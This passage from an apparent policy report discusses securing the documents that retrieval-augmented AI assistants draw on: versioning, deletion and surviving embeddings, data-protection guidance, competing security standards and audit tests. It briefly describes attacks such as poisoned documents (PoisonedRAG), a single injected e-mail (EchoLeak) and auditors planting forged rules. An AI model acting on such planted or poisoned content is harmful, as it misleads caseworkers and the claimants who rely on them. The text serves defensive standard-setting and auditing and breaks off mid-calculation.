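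Each document's record should identify the source owner by post as well as by name, so that the agency's notes don't lose their owners when managers change jobs. Each document also needs a review date and a rule for what happens when that date passes. The assistant could stop using an overdue staff note until its owner confirms it. Automatically removing an official rule would be dangerous, because a rule such as HS-14 remains in force even if its review is late. The software should instead alert the policy department and its superiors.

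Which version of a document applies depends on the date in question. HS-14 raised the limit to eighteen hours from 6 April 2026, but in May a caseworker may still have to decide a claim about February, when the limit was sixteen. The agency therefore has to keep version 7, with a start and an end date, and the search should select the version that applied on the relevant date. If the caseworker gives no date, the assistant can ask for one or state which period its answer covers. One of Müller and colleagues' participants added that organisations have to define what counts as a new version. At the agency, any change to a number should count, though correcting a comma might not.

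Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-duplicates are harder because they may differ in the very limit they state. An official rule overrides a staff note, but if two notes of equal standing disagree, the assistant should present both, with links, and report the conflict to their owners. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Copilot did roughly this. Given one sales report that showed growth and another that showed decline, it presented both claims, which would let a reader see that something was wrong.

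The index also needs upkeep. If the agency replaces its embedding model, the embeddings of new questions are no longer comparable with those of old passages, and retrieval deteriorates. Müller and colleagues call this embedding drift. Recomputing every embedding with the new model before switching over prevents the problem.

### A withdrawn rule and its copies

Suppose the policy department abolishes winter payments and withdraws HS-9, the rule that governed them. An editor removes the page from the website in a minute, but by then copies of HS-9 exist in many other places.

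| Where the text survives | Why it is there | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | Staff need it for old claims and appeals | Add an end date and move it to an archive |
| Passages and embeddings | Indexing software copied the page | Remove both and check that neither remains |
| Keyword index | It lists the words separately | Remove the entries or rebuild the index |
| Summaries and memory notes | A model wrote them from HS-9 | Write them again from the remaining sources |
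| Cache of frequent answers | Reusing an answer saves time | Discard every answer that drew on HS-9 |
| Stored conversations | They document past advice | Keep them only as long as necessary, and out of the search |
| Staff notes that quote HS-9 | Managers pasted the text | Ask the owners to correct them |
| Backups | They protect against data loss | Repeat the deletion after restoring one |

All data derived from HS-9 needs attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out four steps: find the derived copies, invalidate them, clear the caches, and rebuild what is left from authorised sources. The provenance identifiers on each passage make the first step possible. Cached answers need them too, so that software can discard an answer when any document behind it changes. A cache must also respect permissions, or it may give a caseworker an answer meant for a member of the fraud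 team.

Many memory systems omit these steps. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that forgetting usually changes one copy of a record while its summaries and embeddings survive. Some systems only lower a record's weight over time, so a relevant query can still retrieve it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record left about as much of it recoverable from the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summaries, deleting them or replacing the text with a redaction marker each removed the recoverable information in every setting tested.

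*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) traces copies of a forgotten record through a dependency graph. It deletes items that rest only on that record but keeps those that have other valid sources. This avoids needless loss, but a summary of five benefit rules may still contain the amount from HS-9 after HS-9 is deleted. The agency would have to rewrite the summary from the other four rules.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) found that other documents can also supply the deleted fact in different words. It proposes deleting everything whose embedding is close to the deleted entry's. This would be reckless for benefit rules, because the agency would delete both the old and new versions of HS-14, which have almost the same embedding. Searching for similar passages is still a good way to list candidates for someone to check.

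### Copilot and the delay after deletion

Even an index that follows every deletion takes some time to update. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured this delay in Copilot for Microsoft 365, using documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. They deleted a document, or removed some text from it, and kept asking the same question until the information disappeared from the answers. The average time ranged from 42 seconds to about three minutes, depending on the test. In one example, Copilot still linked to a deleted report, but the link no longer worked, so a reader could not check the source.

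RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain that Copilot searched an index that the software updated only at intervals. Permission changes can lag in the same way. If a manager shares a personnel file by mistake and withdraws access before anyone opens it, the assistant may already have indexed the file and may still answer from it. The researchers accept such delays for public documents or non-binding advice, because constant updating slows the system and costs more.

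Microsoft can change its cloud service at any time, so the 2024 measurement may no longer hold. Anyone who builds an index still faces the same design problem. A three-minute delay hardly matters when the department withdraws HS-9, but it may matter a great deal for a file on a colleague's illness. The agency could filter by the copied permissions first, then check the few selected passages against the file server before the model reads them. A standard could require this live check for restricted documents and let each operator set its own maximum delay for ordinary updates.

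### Embeddings that survive deletion

A database may report that a record is gone while its embedding remains on disk. Many vector databases link each embedding to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and searches follow these links. Removing an embedding breaks some of the paths, so the software often just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results, which engineers call soft deletion.

Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in each of three systems and deleted 500. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted articles, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from its index file. The type of FAISS index they tested had no delete function. They could not extract embeddings from Weaviate, but its files grew after the deletion, which is only indirect evidence that the deleted data remained. They also recovered names from 98 biographies that the software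 had marked as deleted.

To exploit this, a thief needs access to the stored files or to a backup, not just to the assistant. But soft deletion can also affect ordinary searches, because they still pass through the deleted entries. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which it calls semantic erasure. For every relevant question *q*, the results after deletion should be statistically indistinguishable from those of a database that never contained the record *x*:

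$$R_{\text{after deleting }x}(q)\;\approx\;R_{\text{never stored }x}(q)$$

In one experiment by Chakraborttii and colleagues, 95% of the result sets differed between soft deletion and true deletion. But the researchers placed every question very close to a deleted item, so the effect would probably be much smaller for ordinary questions.

Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes the old embeddings from the live system but not from backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when someone requests deletion. In their tests, nobody could then recover any personal details. This protects a backup only if the embeddings were already encrypted when the agency made the backup and no copy of the key survives. The researchers found that an ordinary database deletion could leave the key recoverable.

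A reasonable requirement would be to exclude a deleted source from search immediately and to set a deadline for physically removing it and for its backups to expire. Research offers little help in choosing the deadline. Liu and colleagues found that papers on takedown and erasure typically measured refusals, overlapping text or reconstruction, and did not show that the source was gone.

### Personal data and the German guidance

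For documents about people, much of this good practice is a legal duty in the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must keep personal data accurate, use it only for defined purposes and keep it no longer than necessary. People can ask to see data about them, to have it corrected and, in many cases, to have it erased. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, applied these duties to retrieval in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025).

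On 17 October, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) announced guidance for companies and public bodies that use or plan to use retrieval-augmented AI systems. The guidance creates no new duties, but it comes from the authorities that supervise GDPR compliance. It covers systems that use embeddings and vector databases, normally on the organisation's own computers, but not systems that query conventional databases directly. It therefore contains little specific advice on agents that search folders with grep, although the GDPR still applies to them.

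The Datenschutzkonferenz considers retrieval helpful for accuracy because errors in documents are easier to correct than errors in a model. But an organisation using retrieval has to check regularly that its documents are sound, current and complete. It should also remove distracting page headers, split text into self-contained passages and choose an embedding model trained in the language of the documents. The model that writes the answers may still rely on its training instead of the documents, so the Datenschutzkonferenz suggests instructing it to answer only from them.

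The authorities require an organisation to verify that it may lawfully use outside sources and that they are suitable and accurate. According to the guidance, web search regularly fails these requirements. This gives the agency a further reason not to use open web search for questions about individual claimants.

The guidance recommends controlling access through roles and separating data by client or function, both in the vector database and in the original documents. An organisation cannot control which users draw on which pieces of knowledge inside a language model. Retrieval does not require data to become part of the model, so the authorities accept its use even for health data or criminal records if the organisation meets the legal requirements.

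Access roles also help enforce purpose limitation. A caseworker who both decides claims and trains colleagues should be assigned the role for her current task before she queries the system. The organisation also has to consider whether turning old documents into embeddings still fits the purpose for which it collected them. A claimant who sent a medical letter to support one application may not expect it to become searchable for every other application. The organisation should remove or anonymise unnecessary personal details before indexing.

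Experiments on soft deletion suggest that removing an entry from view in a vector database may leave its embedding on disk. Correction and erasure may therefore be harder than they look in the guidance, where entries have addresses and an organisation can delete them individually or when a retention period ends. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that leaving the embedding there may breach the GDPR, but they rely partly on European guidelines (5/2019) that concern search engines. Whether a hidden embedding counts as erased is a question for regulators and courts, and an agency would be prudent not to depend on a favourable answer.

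BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short note from Bavaria's data protection commissioner, supports that caution. It treats embeddings of personal data as generally still personal data, because a similarity search can reveal the data behind them. It adds that Word and PDF files regularly contain their authors' names. The provenance records that a standard would require regularly contain authors' names too. Hale's name in the history of HS-14 is personal data, so the agency needs a legal basis for keeping it and a date for deleting it.

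According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, retrieval leaves several problems with the language model unsolved. Connecting an unlawfully trained model to well-kept documents does not make its training lawful. Nobody can fully explain how the model produces an answer, although a record of the retrieved passages shows what it received. The model may also link a retrieved name with something it learned about the same person in training, which may breach purpose limitation without any visible sign in the answer. The authorities consider the question of how to fulfil the rights to correction and erasure in language models themselves largely unsolved.

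BayLfD distinguishes between what an organisation can do alone and what requires its supplier's help. An agency can correct a claimant's date of birth in its own files, reindex the file and clear the old answers. If the model learned a wrong date in training, the agency needs the supplier's help, which it should secure in the contract before connecting any documents.

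## Who writes the rules now, and whether a dedicated standard is needed

If the benefits agency tried to follow all the official security advice that bears on its corpus, it would find documents from American, French, German, British and pan-European bodies, most of them about AI systems in general. This advice was often written with training data in mind, so the agency's staff would have to work out whether a sentence about "data" also covers a rule such as HS-14.

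### Advice from security agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the information sheet *AI Data Security* (May 2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its ten recommended practices cover reliable sources and provenance, integrity checks, signatures, trusted infrastructure, classification and access, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, deletion, and regular risk assessment.

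Some of these practices suit a corpus well. The agencies want operators to track the provenance of data for "training and operating" AI systems, which includes documents that a system fetches when it answers. They recommend a signed, append-only record of changes, which people can add to but not rewrite. That would work for the history of HS-14, but less well for a claimant's letter that the agency later has to erase. The sheet acknowledges that operators may need to delete older material.

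They also recommend that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input. An answer that drew on a fraud note would then be as restricted as the note. Software can enforce this rule, and an assessor can test it.

The advice on signatures fits retrieval less well because it covers datasets for training, fine-tuning and other processes that "affect model parameters", and retrieval doesn't change those parameters. Read literally, it gives the benefits agency no reason to sign HS-14, although the same paragraph recommends that whoever revises data should sign the revision. The practice on deletion covers wiping drives before someone reuses or discards them. It doesn't address an embedding that survives deletion on a drive still in use.

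A year earlier, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, described how a vector database supplies a model with documents in its 2024 guide to generative AI. It recommended that organisations map all their external data sources, including those the system uses after it goes live, and assess the "level of confidence" in each. It also wrote that an AI system's answers must respect users' access rights. But the guide excluded data quality, which ANSSI took to include a dataset's origin and accuracy. The benefits agency could therefore follow the recommendation by listing its legal database and marking it "high confidence", without recording who wrote the documents in it.

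Campus Cyber, a French centre where companies and public bodies work together on cybersecurity, published the *Guide implémentation Sécurité IA*, which turns the 2024 recommendations into concrete measures but does not cover agents. The need for a second guide suggests that the recommendations were hard to apply as they stood.

ANSSI's guide of 17 November 2026 is the only published security document compared here that is entirely about retrieval. Its stated scope includes much of what a dedicated standard would have to cover. The title describes the contents as recommendations, and they are probably voluntary. In ANSSI's backup guide, *Sauvegarde des systèmes d’information*, the recommendations have no normative force unless a regulation provides otherwise, according to a notice in the guide.

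### The European standard and the British code behind it

The closest thing to a formal standard is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the European standards body ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. It grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025 and has the same 13 principles, arranged in five phases from design to end of life. The principles include protecting assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, and disposing of data properly.

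This text is more useful to an assessor than the agencies' advice. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate a system against the provisions.

The vocabulary, however, comes from model training. ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into training datasets, so a forged staff note in the benefits agency's library doesn't count. Other terms may still cover the note. ETSI's definition of a prompt includes context as well as questions, its definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content from inputs, and it lists indirect prompt injection as a risk that distinguishes AI from traditional software. But ETSI doesn't define retrieval, corpus or index in its list of terms, so two competent assessors could disagree about which provisions apply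 to HS-14.

A European Standard has more formal weight than a guide, but the duties it creates fall on standards bodies. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Following EN 304 223 remains voluntary for the benefits agency.

### Risk lists and management standards

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software. Its 2025 list for language-model applications has an entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and its 2026 list for agents has one on memory and context poisoning. OWASP can revise its lists quickly, so they keep up with new designs fairly well. The lists rank risks and suggest remedies, but they don't set requirements that an organisation can pass or fail.

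The lists are more useful as a starting point for analysing a system. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) applies OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, to a generic retrieval-augmented system and scores the risks. The risks it treats as significant include poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information.

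The international standards bodies ISO and IEC concentrate on how organisations are run. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for managing AI, and an outside body can certify an organisation against it. One of its controls calls for a documented process for recording the provenance of data in AI systems. The benefits agency would still have to decide whether to apply that process to individual documents and passages.

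In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have been preparing standards to support the EU AI Act, including one on cybersecurity. The standards follow the Act's scope, which is much wider than data sources.

### NIST controls that already apply

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the most detailed set of general requirements. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls, which are specific security measures that a regulator can require and an assessor can test. US federal agencies must apply controls from it to their systems. NIST also publishes baselines, which are preselected sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

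The catalogue has no control written for retrieval, but several controls apply to it.

| Control | What it requires, in brief | What it could mean for the benefits agency | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | Enforce approved access rights | Caseworkers outside the fraud team never receive passages from its notes | Yes |
| CM-3, Configuration Change Control | Review and approve changes to the system | Pryce approves Hale's edit, if the agency counts the corpus as part of the system | Yes |
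| SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to specified software and information | Software compares HS-14 with its approved hash | Yes |
| SI-10(5), Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats | Accept inputs only from specified sources or in specified formats | The assistant fetches web pages only from an approved list | No |
| SR-4, Provenance | Keep valid provenance for specified systems, components and associated data | Each version of HS-14 has a recorded editor and history | No |

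In these codes, SI stands for "System and Information Integrity".

SI-7 and SR-4 each contain a blank in which the organisation specifies what the control covers. If the benefits agency fills SI-7's blank with "application code and server settings", it can comply without checking HS-14. Provenance depends even more on the organisation's choices, because none of the security baselines includes SR-4.

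### What NIST plans to add

NIST is preparing overlays to adapt the catalogue to AI. An overlay is a set of changes that fits general controls to one kind of system. It can select controls, reword them, add guidance and fill in values the controls leave open.

In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained that NIST thought this necessary because existing guidelines on AI security are often very high-level, and organisations need ones that assessors can apply consistently. MeriTalk quotes their colleague Megas, who heard the same request for guidance on specific controls at a NIST workshop.

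The generative AI overlay is the most relevant to retrieval. Under the 2025 plan, it covers retrieval from an organisation's own documents, the web, or both, whether the organisation or a supplier hosts the model. The plan is limited to internal users who summarise or analyse material for the business, which includes the benefits agency's assistant for caseworkers but not its assistant for the public.

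NIST (2026) set out its method in an annotated outline for the overlay on predictive AI, which covers uses such as screening job applications. Its staff match each attack in NIST's taxonomy to controls that counter it, note which of those controls the moderate baseline already includes, and tailor the controls to the use. The same format could also work for retrieval. An entry for SI-7 might read as follows.

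| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The operator has a list of every source the system can fetch from |
| Value for the blank | Every document, passage and embedding the system can retrieve |
| Added guidance | Compare official rules with a signed manifest; for web pages, keep a copy of what the system fetched |
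| Related attack | Poisoning of retrieved documents |

With that value in the blank, the agency could no longer comply by checking only its software.

It is unclear how far NIST will go in this direction. NIST proposed extra discussion for all 11 sample controls in the outline's summary table and a parameter value for one, but it didn't change any of the requirements themselves. If the generative overlay follows the same pattern, it will mostly explain existing requirements. However, these are only samples, and NIST also asked for suggestions of controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

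The project also appears to be behind schedule. NIST intended to release drafts of the general method and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. It planned to release the generative volume, IR 8605B, after that and to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. In May, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), NIST still expected to release a broader cybersecurity profile for AI that summer, along with overlay guidance. But the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft overlay when NIST updated it on 20 October, and the newest document on it was the January outline.

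That update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September 2026 had required US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The planned scope still includes generative and predictive systems, agents and developers. NIST left its earlier documents unaltered, so finding all of the project's work requires searching under both names.

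NIST says the finished overlays will be optional and that organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### The documents compared

| Document | Issuer | Retrieved data | How testable the wording is | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | NSA, CISA, FBI and three partner agencies | Covers data for operating AI, but some practices fit only training | Mixed: some precise technical advice, some "as much as possible" | Nobody, by itself |
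| EN 304 223, December 2025, based on the British code | ETSI | Broad principles; defines poisoning only for training data | Fairly testable: "shall" and "should", with a companion on assessment | Nobody directly; national bodies had to adopt it |
| Guide to RAG, November 2026 | ANSSI | Its whole subject | Recommendations | Probably nobody, unless a regulation requires it |
| Top-ten lists, 2025 and 2026 | OWASP | Entries on embeddings and on memory | Low: names risks and remedies | Nobody |
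| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | ISO and IEC | Provenance as part of general data management | Certifiable, mostly at the level of processes | Organisations that choose it or accept it by contract |
| Standards for the EU AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | Within general AI cybersecurity | Depends on the final texts | Depends on the Act |
| SP 800-53, 2020 | NIST | No control written for retrieval, but several apply | High, once the organisation has filled in the blanks | US federal agencies |
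| Generative overlay (planned) | NIST | Explicitly includes local and web retrieval | Consistent assessment is a stated aim | Nobody |

SP 800-53 is the only text here that already binds a large group of organisations, and it has no control specific to retrieval. ANSSI's guide and NIST's planned overlay deal with retrieval directly, but neither seems likely to bind anyone by itself.

### The argument for a dedicated standard

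The case for a dedicated standard has four premises:

1. Someone who controls a data source can change a system's answers without touching the model.
2. Present rules leave gaps in the protection of data sources.
3. A standard could close those gaps with requirements that assessors can test.
4. The benefits of such a standard would exceed its costs.

If all four claims are true, someone should write a dedicated standard. But some are better supported than others, and the objections to them affect what kind of standard would make sense.

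### Whether sources can change answers on their own

The experimental evidence is strong, since PoisonedRAG needed only a few planted texts and EchoLeak only one e-mail.

A sceptic could reply that the serious cases are ordinary break-ins. An intruder who gets into the policy department's publishing software and changes HS-14 creates the same problem for the agency as one who changes the payroll file. General security standards already deal with intruders, so it's not obvious that documents need special treatment just because a language model reads them.

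That argument is reasonable for official rules but much weaker for mailboxes and web pages, where the attacker uses a route that the operator left open on purpose. ANSSI's 2024 guide includes an attack of this general kind, in which someone with access to an outside resource sends the AI system a malicious reply. The operator's own access controls may work perfectly during such an attack. A dedicated standard would therefore add most for sources that outsiders can write to, and least for a small library that a few editors already guard well.

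The amount of real harm is harder to establish, because nobody seems to have counted how often the real attacks that ANSSI warns of occur or how many wrong answers they have caused.

### Whether existing controls suffice

NIST's own staff make the best argument that existing security standards cover retrieval-augmented systems. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* adds that many organisations already apply SP 800-53 and have procedures for assessing whether its controls work. Ammann and colleagues also drew on general security guidelines and industry standards when they built their framework for securing retrieval-augmented systems. For example, AC-3, the access enforcement control in SP 800-53, prohibits showing a fraud note to a caseworker who isn't authorised to see it, even though the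 control doesn't mention embeddings.

An organisation can comply with a general control and still miss the problem. Suppose an assessor tests AC-3 by trying to open the fraud team's folder from a caseworker's account. The file server denies access, and the agency passes. But the assessor has not tested the assistant, which still quotes notes from that folder because its index did not keep the notes' permissions.

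Existing controls would cover much of what retrieval needs if standards told operators to apply them to the index, the cache of answers and the system's memory as well as the original documents. A few requirements probably need new text, such as that a memory note should keep the class of the least trusted document behind it, and that content from outsiders should not be able to trigger certain actions. Operators shouldn't have to rely on an assessor to find these requirements implied somewhere in a catalogue as large as SP 800-53.

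ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* supports both applying existing cybersecurity regulations and writing new rules for the particular features of AI. That balance seems right for data sources. Existing rules do have gaps, but the gaps are narrow enough that an overlay, which adds requirements to an existing standard, could close most of them. A separate standard would have to repeat hundreds of general requirements on passwords, backups and staff training, or refer to another standard for them.

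### Whether requirements can stay testable

Present guidance shows how easily a sensible recommendation can become impossible to fail. Small changes would make some of it testable.

| Present advice | Why an assessor can't settle it | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible" (NSA) | The operator decides what is possible | The operator keeps a list of approved sources, and the system can't fetch from any other |
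| Assess the level of confidence in external sources (ANSSI, 2024) | Almost any assessment will do | Each source has a class based on who can write to it, and a named official has approved the class |
| Verify "as much as possible" that new data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate (NSA) | It sets no method and no end point | Every route into the corpus has a documented check, which rejects test documents that break its rules |

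The testable versions check only what an operator does, not whether the corpus is accurate, and an approved source can still publish a mistake.

A more serious objection is that system designs change faster than standards do. For example, the overlays depend on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and the January outline maps attacks from the 2025 edition to controls. By November 2026, NIST had drafted a new edition that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately (NIST, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presents the new taxonomy as a basis for other standards, so NIST may have to revise its mapping before it finishes the first overlays.

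ANSSI has a similar problem with new designs. An assistant that decides which folders to search involves both agents and retrieval, which ANSSI covers in separate guides. It published the guide to agents, *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, on 30 October 2026, less than three weeks before the guide to retrieval. The guide to agents is part of *Les Essentiels*, a series of short guides on cybersecurity in general, and ANSSI warns that it may update guides in the series as experience, threats and technology change.

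A standard can reduce this problem by not tying its requirements to particular components. A requirement to encrypt the vector database, for example, does not apply to an operator whose agent searches files with grep. The German data protection guidance has this weakness because it is written around vector databases.

Requirements would last longer if they applied to the text that reaches the model, because a system has to give the model the text it found, whatever search method it uses. A standard could require the operator to show where any retrieved text the model received came from, which version it was, and which checks it passed. That works for an index, a shared folder or a mailbox. It would not work for a design that stored documents in a model's parameters, but those documents would be training data and would need different rules.

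Some requirements would still become outdated. A standard could put these in an annex reviewed every year and keep the main text for requirements that don't depend on the design.

### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

This premise has the weakest support. A requirement is worth imposing if it prevents more loss than it costs:

$$(p_0-p_1)\times L>C$$

Here *p*₀ is the expected number of harmful incidents a year without the requirement, *p*₁ the number with it, *L* the average loss from an incident, and *C* the yearly cost of complying. Nobody seems to have a reliable value of *p*₀ for attacks on corpora. Estimates of the reduction from *p*₀ to *p*₁ come mostly from small laboratory tests of defences, often with older models.

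Rough numbers still help to separate cheap requirements from expensive ones, and a lack of evidence counts more heavily against the expensive ones. In an invented example, a forged rule wrongly stops a housing supplement of £60 a week for 200 claimants, and the agency takes four weeks to notice. The claimants go without £48,000, and the agency also has to handle their appeals. If a manifest and second-person approval for official rules cost £10,000 a year, they would pay for themselves by preventing one such incident about every five years. If applying the same approval to every staff note cost £200,000 a year, it would have to prevent about four incidents a year.

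The limited evidence on defences is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring content filters or voting schemes than against requiring write permissions and hashes. Hashes also catch ordinary mistakes, such as accidental overwrites, so an operator can justify them without knowing how often attackers poison a corpus.

Small organisations could still face costs out of proportion to their risk. The *Guide de la génération augmentée par récupération (RAG)* (2024), from the French government's directorate for businesses (DGE), tells firms that they can adopt the technology without in-house skills in AI or even IT, and that their data can be everyday e-mails and PDFs. A firm that follows this advice may have nobody who can maintain a signed manifest.

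Current security guidance is written for organisations very different from a small charity that runs a chatbot for its volunteers. NIST's outline is for operators that already have a cybersecurity programme and have implemented the moderate baseline. The NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves (protected areas for processing data) and certified storage devices. If a standard required all this of the charity, it would probably either ignore the standard or give up the chatbot.

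DGE's guide also notes that a firm using existing commercial software won't have to deal with the technical details itself. A standard could therefore get around the problem by making the supplier responsible for hashes, permission labels and removing deleted documents from the index. The supplier would do this work once and spread the cost over all its customers. The charity would still have to decide which folders and mailboxes to connect and who looks after the documents in them.

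The heavier duties could apply only where a wrong answer can seriously harm someone. The benefits agency would then need a second person to approve its official rules, but the charity wouldn't need this for its opening hours. With those limits, the benefits probably outweigh the burden, but a trial in a few public bodies would provide better evidence than any argument based on laboratory attacks.

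### Who should write it

NIST is the strongest candidate to write the first text. Its generative AI overlay already includes retrieval in its scope, and assessors could use the procedures they know from SP 800-53. The drawbacks are the delay and the overlay's assumption of a moderate baseline. NIST would also have to extend the overlay to public assistants, because these assistants answer people who have no other way to check an agency's rules.

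Other bodies don't need to wait for NIST, because any stakeholder or community of interest can write an overlay, as Pillitteri and Vassilev point out. Several benefits agencies could draft one for their own kind of assistant, try it out, and offer the results to NIST. They would know practical details that general standard-setters don't, such as how often rules change and who can approve a correction at short notice. But their overlay would carry little authority elsewhere, and they might be tempted to write requirements they already met.

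ETSI would be the better choice for a formal European standard. It went from the British code to an adopted European Standard in less than a year, which suggests that formal standards need not always be slow, though it had a finished text to start from. ETSI could add a companion specification on retrieval to EN 304 223 and reuse the wording of a tested overlay. CEN and CENELEC could do similar work, but their current task follows the AI Act, and many assistants that answer from documents will fall outside the Act's high-risk category. ISO and IEC could later give the requirements a worldwide audience, but starting there would mean seeking agreement among many countries before anyone had tried the requirements in practice.

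ANSSI has already done work specific to retrieval, and France has a way to turn the agency's advice into rules. DINUM drew on ANSSI's support for the security requirements in *Doctrine IA n°2* and made most of the doctrine's rules mandatory for the state's information systems. One rule is that security must never depend only on the instructions given to an AI. The doctrine covers software development, but this rule would also suit a retrieval-augmented assistant. DINUM's successor could issue a similar doctrine based on ANSSI's new guide, though it would bind only French government bodies.

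OWASP is better suited to maintaining an annex of current attacks than to writing the requirements. The NSA and its partners could publicize a finished text widely, but an information sheet is a poor format for requirements that assessors must interpret consistently.

Too many bodies may end up writing rules. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that the US defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to create its own security assessment framework for the AI it buys. If the Pentagon, NIST and ETSI each defined a data source differently, a supplier might need three sets of records for the same index. Shared definitions would prevent much of this duplication, and agreeing on them would take less time than writing a full standard. ETSI could start by extending its definition of data poisoning from training datasets to any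 data that a model receives.

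## What an auditor could check

A standard for data sources is of little use if nobody can tell whether an operator followed it. An auditor usually has a few days and relies on records kept by the people she is auditing, who want to pass. She therefore needs to know what a genuine pass looks like and how someone might fake it. At the benefits agency, six kinds of evidence would cover most of the requirements.

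| Evidence | What a pass looks like | How the agency could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Source inventory | The list includes every source the assistant can reach, with its owner, its class and who can write to it | Leave out the mailboxes, or disconnect them for the week of the audit |
| Approval records | For each sampled change to an official rule, a second person approved that exact text before publication | Create the approvals afterwards, or let one person use both accounts |
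| Access test | From a caseworker's account, the auditor gets nothing from the fraud team's notes, and none of their text reaches the model | Give her a test account with fewer rights than real caseworkers have |
| Deletion test | A deleted document disappears from answers immediately and from the stored files by the deadline | Hide the document from search and leave the data on disk |
| Retrieval logs | For any past answer, the log identifies the passages the model received and their versions | Edit or leave out awkward entries |
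| Planted test documents | The admission check stops them, or an alert reaches staff before the assistant uses them | Program the check to recognise the auditor's documents |

### Making the tests harder to fake

The auditor should build her own list of sources before she looks at the agency's. She can start with the accounts that the assistant's software uses and check what each one can open. The past year's retrieval log also helps, because a mailbox that the agency disconnected just before the audit will still appear in earlier entries.

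*IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (BIS, 2023), the Indian edition of the international standard for managing AI, recommends that documentation of data include its provenance, the date it was last changed, its intended use, and the rules for keeping and disposing of it. The guidance does not mention who can write to the data, so a standard for retrieval would have to add that.

To check approvals, she should compare two old backups of the official rules, list every difference between them, and ask for the approval behind each difference she samples. Sampling from the approvals file would miss changes that nobody approved. Time-stamps from an outside service would expose approvals that someone added later. She should also check how quickly Pryce worked, since forty approvals in two minutes would satisfy the rule on paper but leave Pryce hardly any time to read the pages.

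One invented note can serve for both the access test and the deletion test. The auditor has the fraud team save a note about a "Marlow indicator", a phrase that appears nowhere else. She then asks about it from the accounts of a fraud officer and a caseworker she has chosen at random. The fraud officer's account must retrieve the note, because otherwise the caseworker's empty result may only mean that the software has not indexed it yet. She also reads the text that the model received, since a filter on the answer could hide a passage that the model should never have been given.

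The team then deletes the note, and the auditor asks the fraud officer's question again. Even if the assistant no longer finds the note, she has to search the index files, the cache of answers and the assistant's memory for surviving copies. A text search will not find an embedding, so she computes the note's embedding and looks for a match among the stored ones. Finally, she has the agency restore a backup to see whether anyone deletes the note again.

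A test that uses planted documents also needs control questions, which would catch an assistant that looks safe only because it refuses to answer. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) offers a small example. Its public dataset has four document collections and 25 questions with reference answers. Ten questions target facts that the researchers manipulated, ten are controls, and five require combining information.

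An auditor can test a forged HS-14 in an isolated copy of the assistant, after checking that the copy has the same software and settings. She should not put a false working limit into the live system, where a caseworker might act on it, but she can plant a rule about a nonexistent benefit there. She should write new documents for each audit and send them by every route into the corpus, including e-mail and the publisher's feed.

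### What a sample can find

It may seem more direct to read a random sample of the corpus and look for forgeries. Suppose that the corpus has *N* documents, *K* of them poisoned, and the auditor reads *n*. Her chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is

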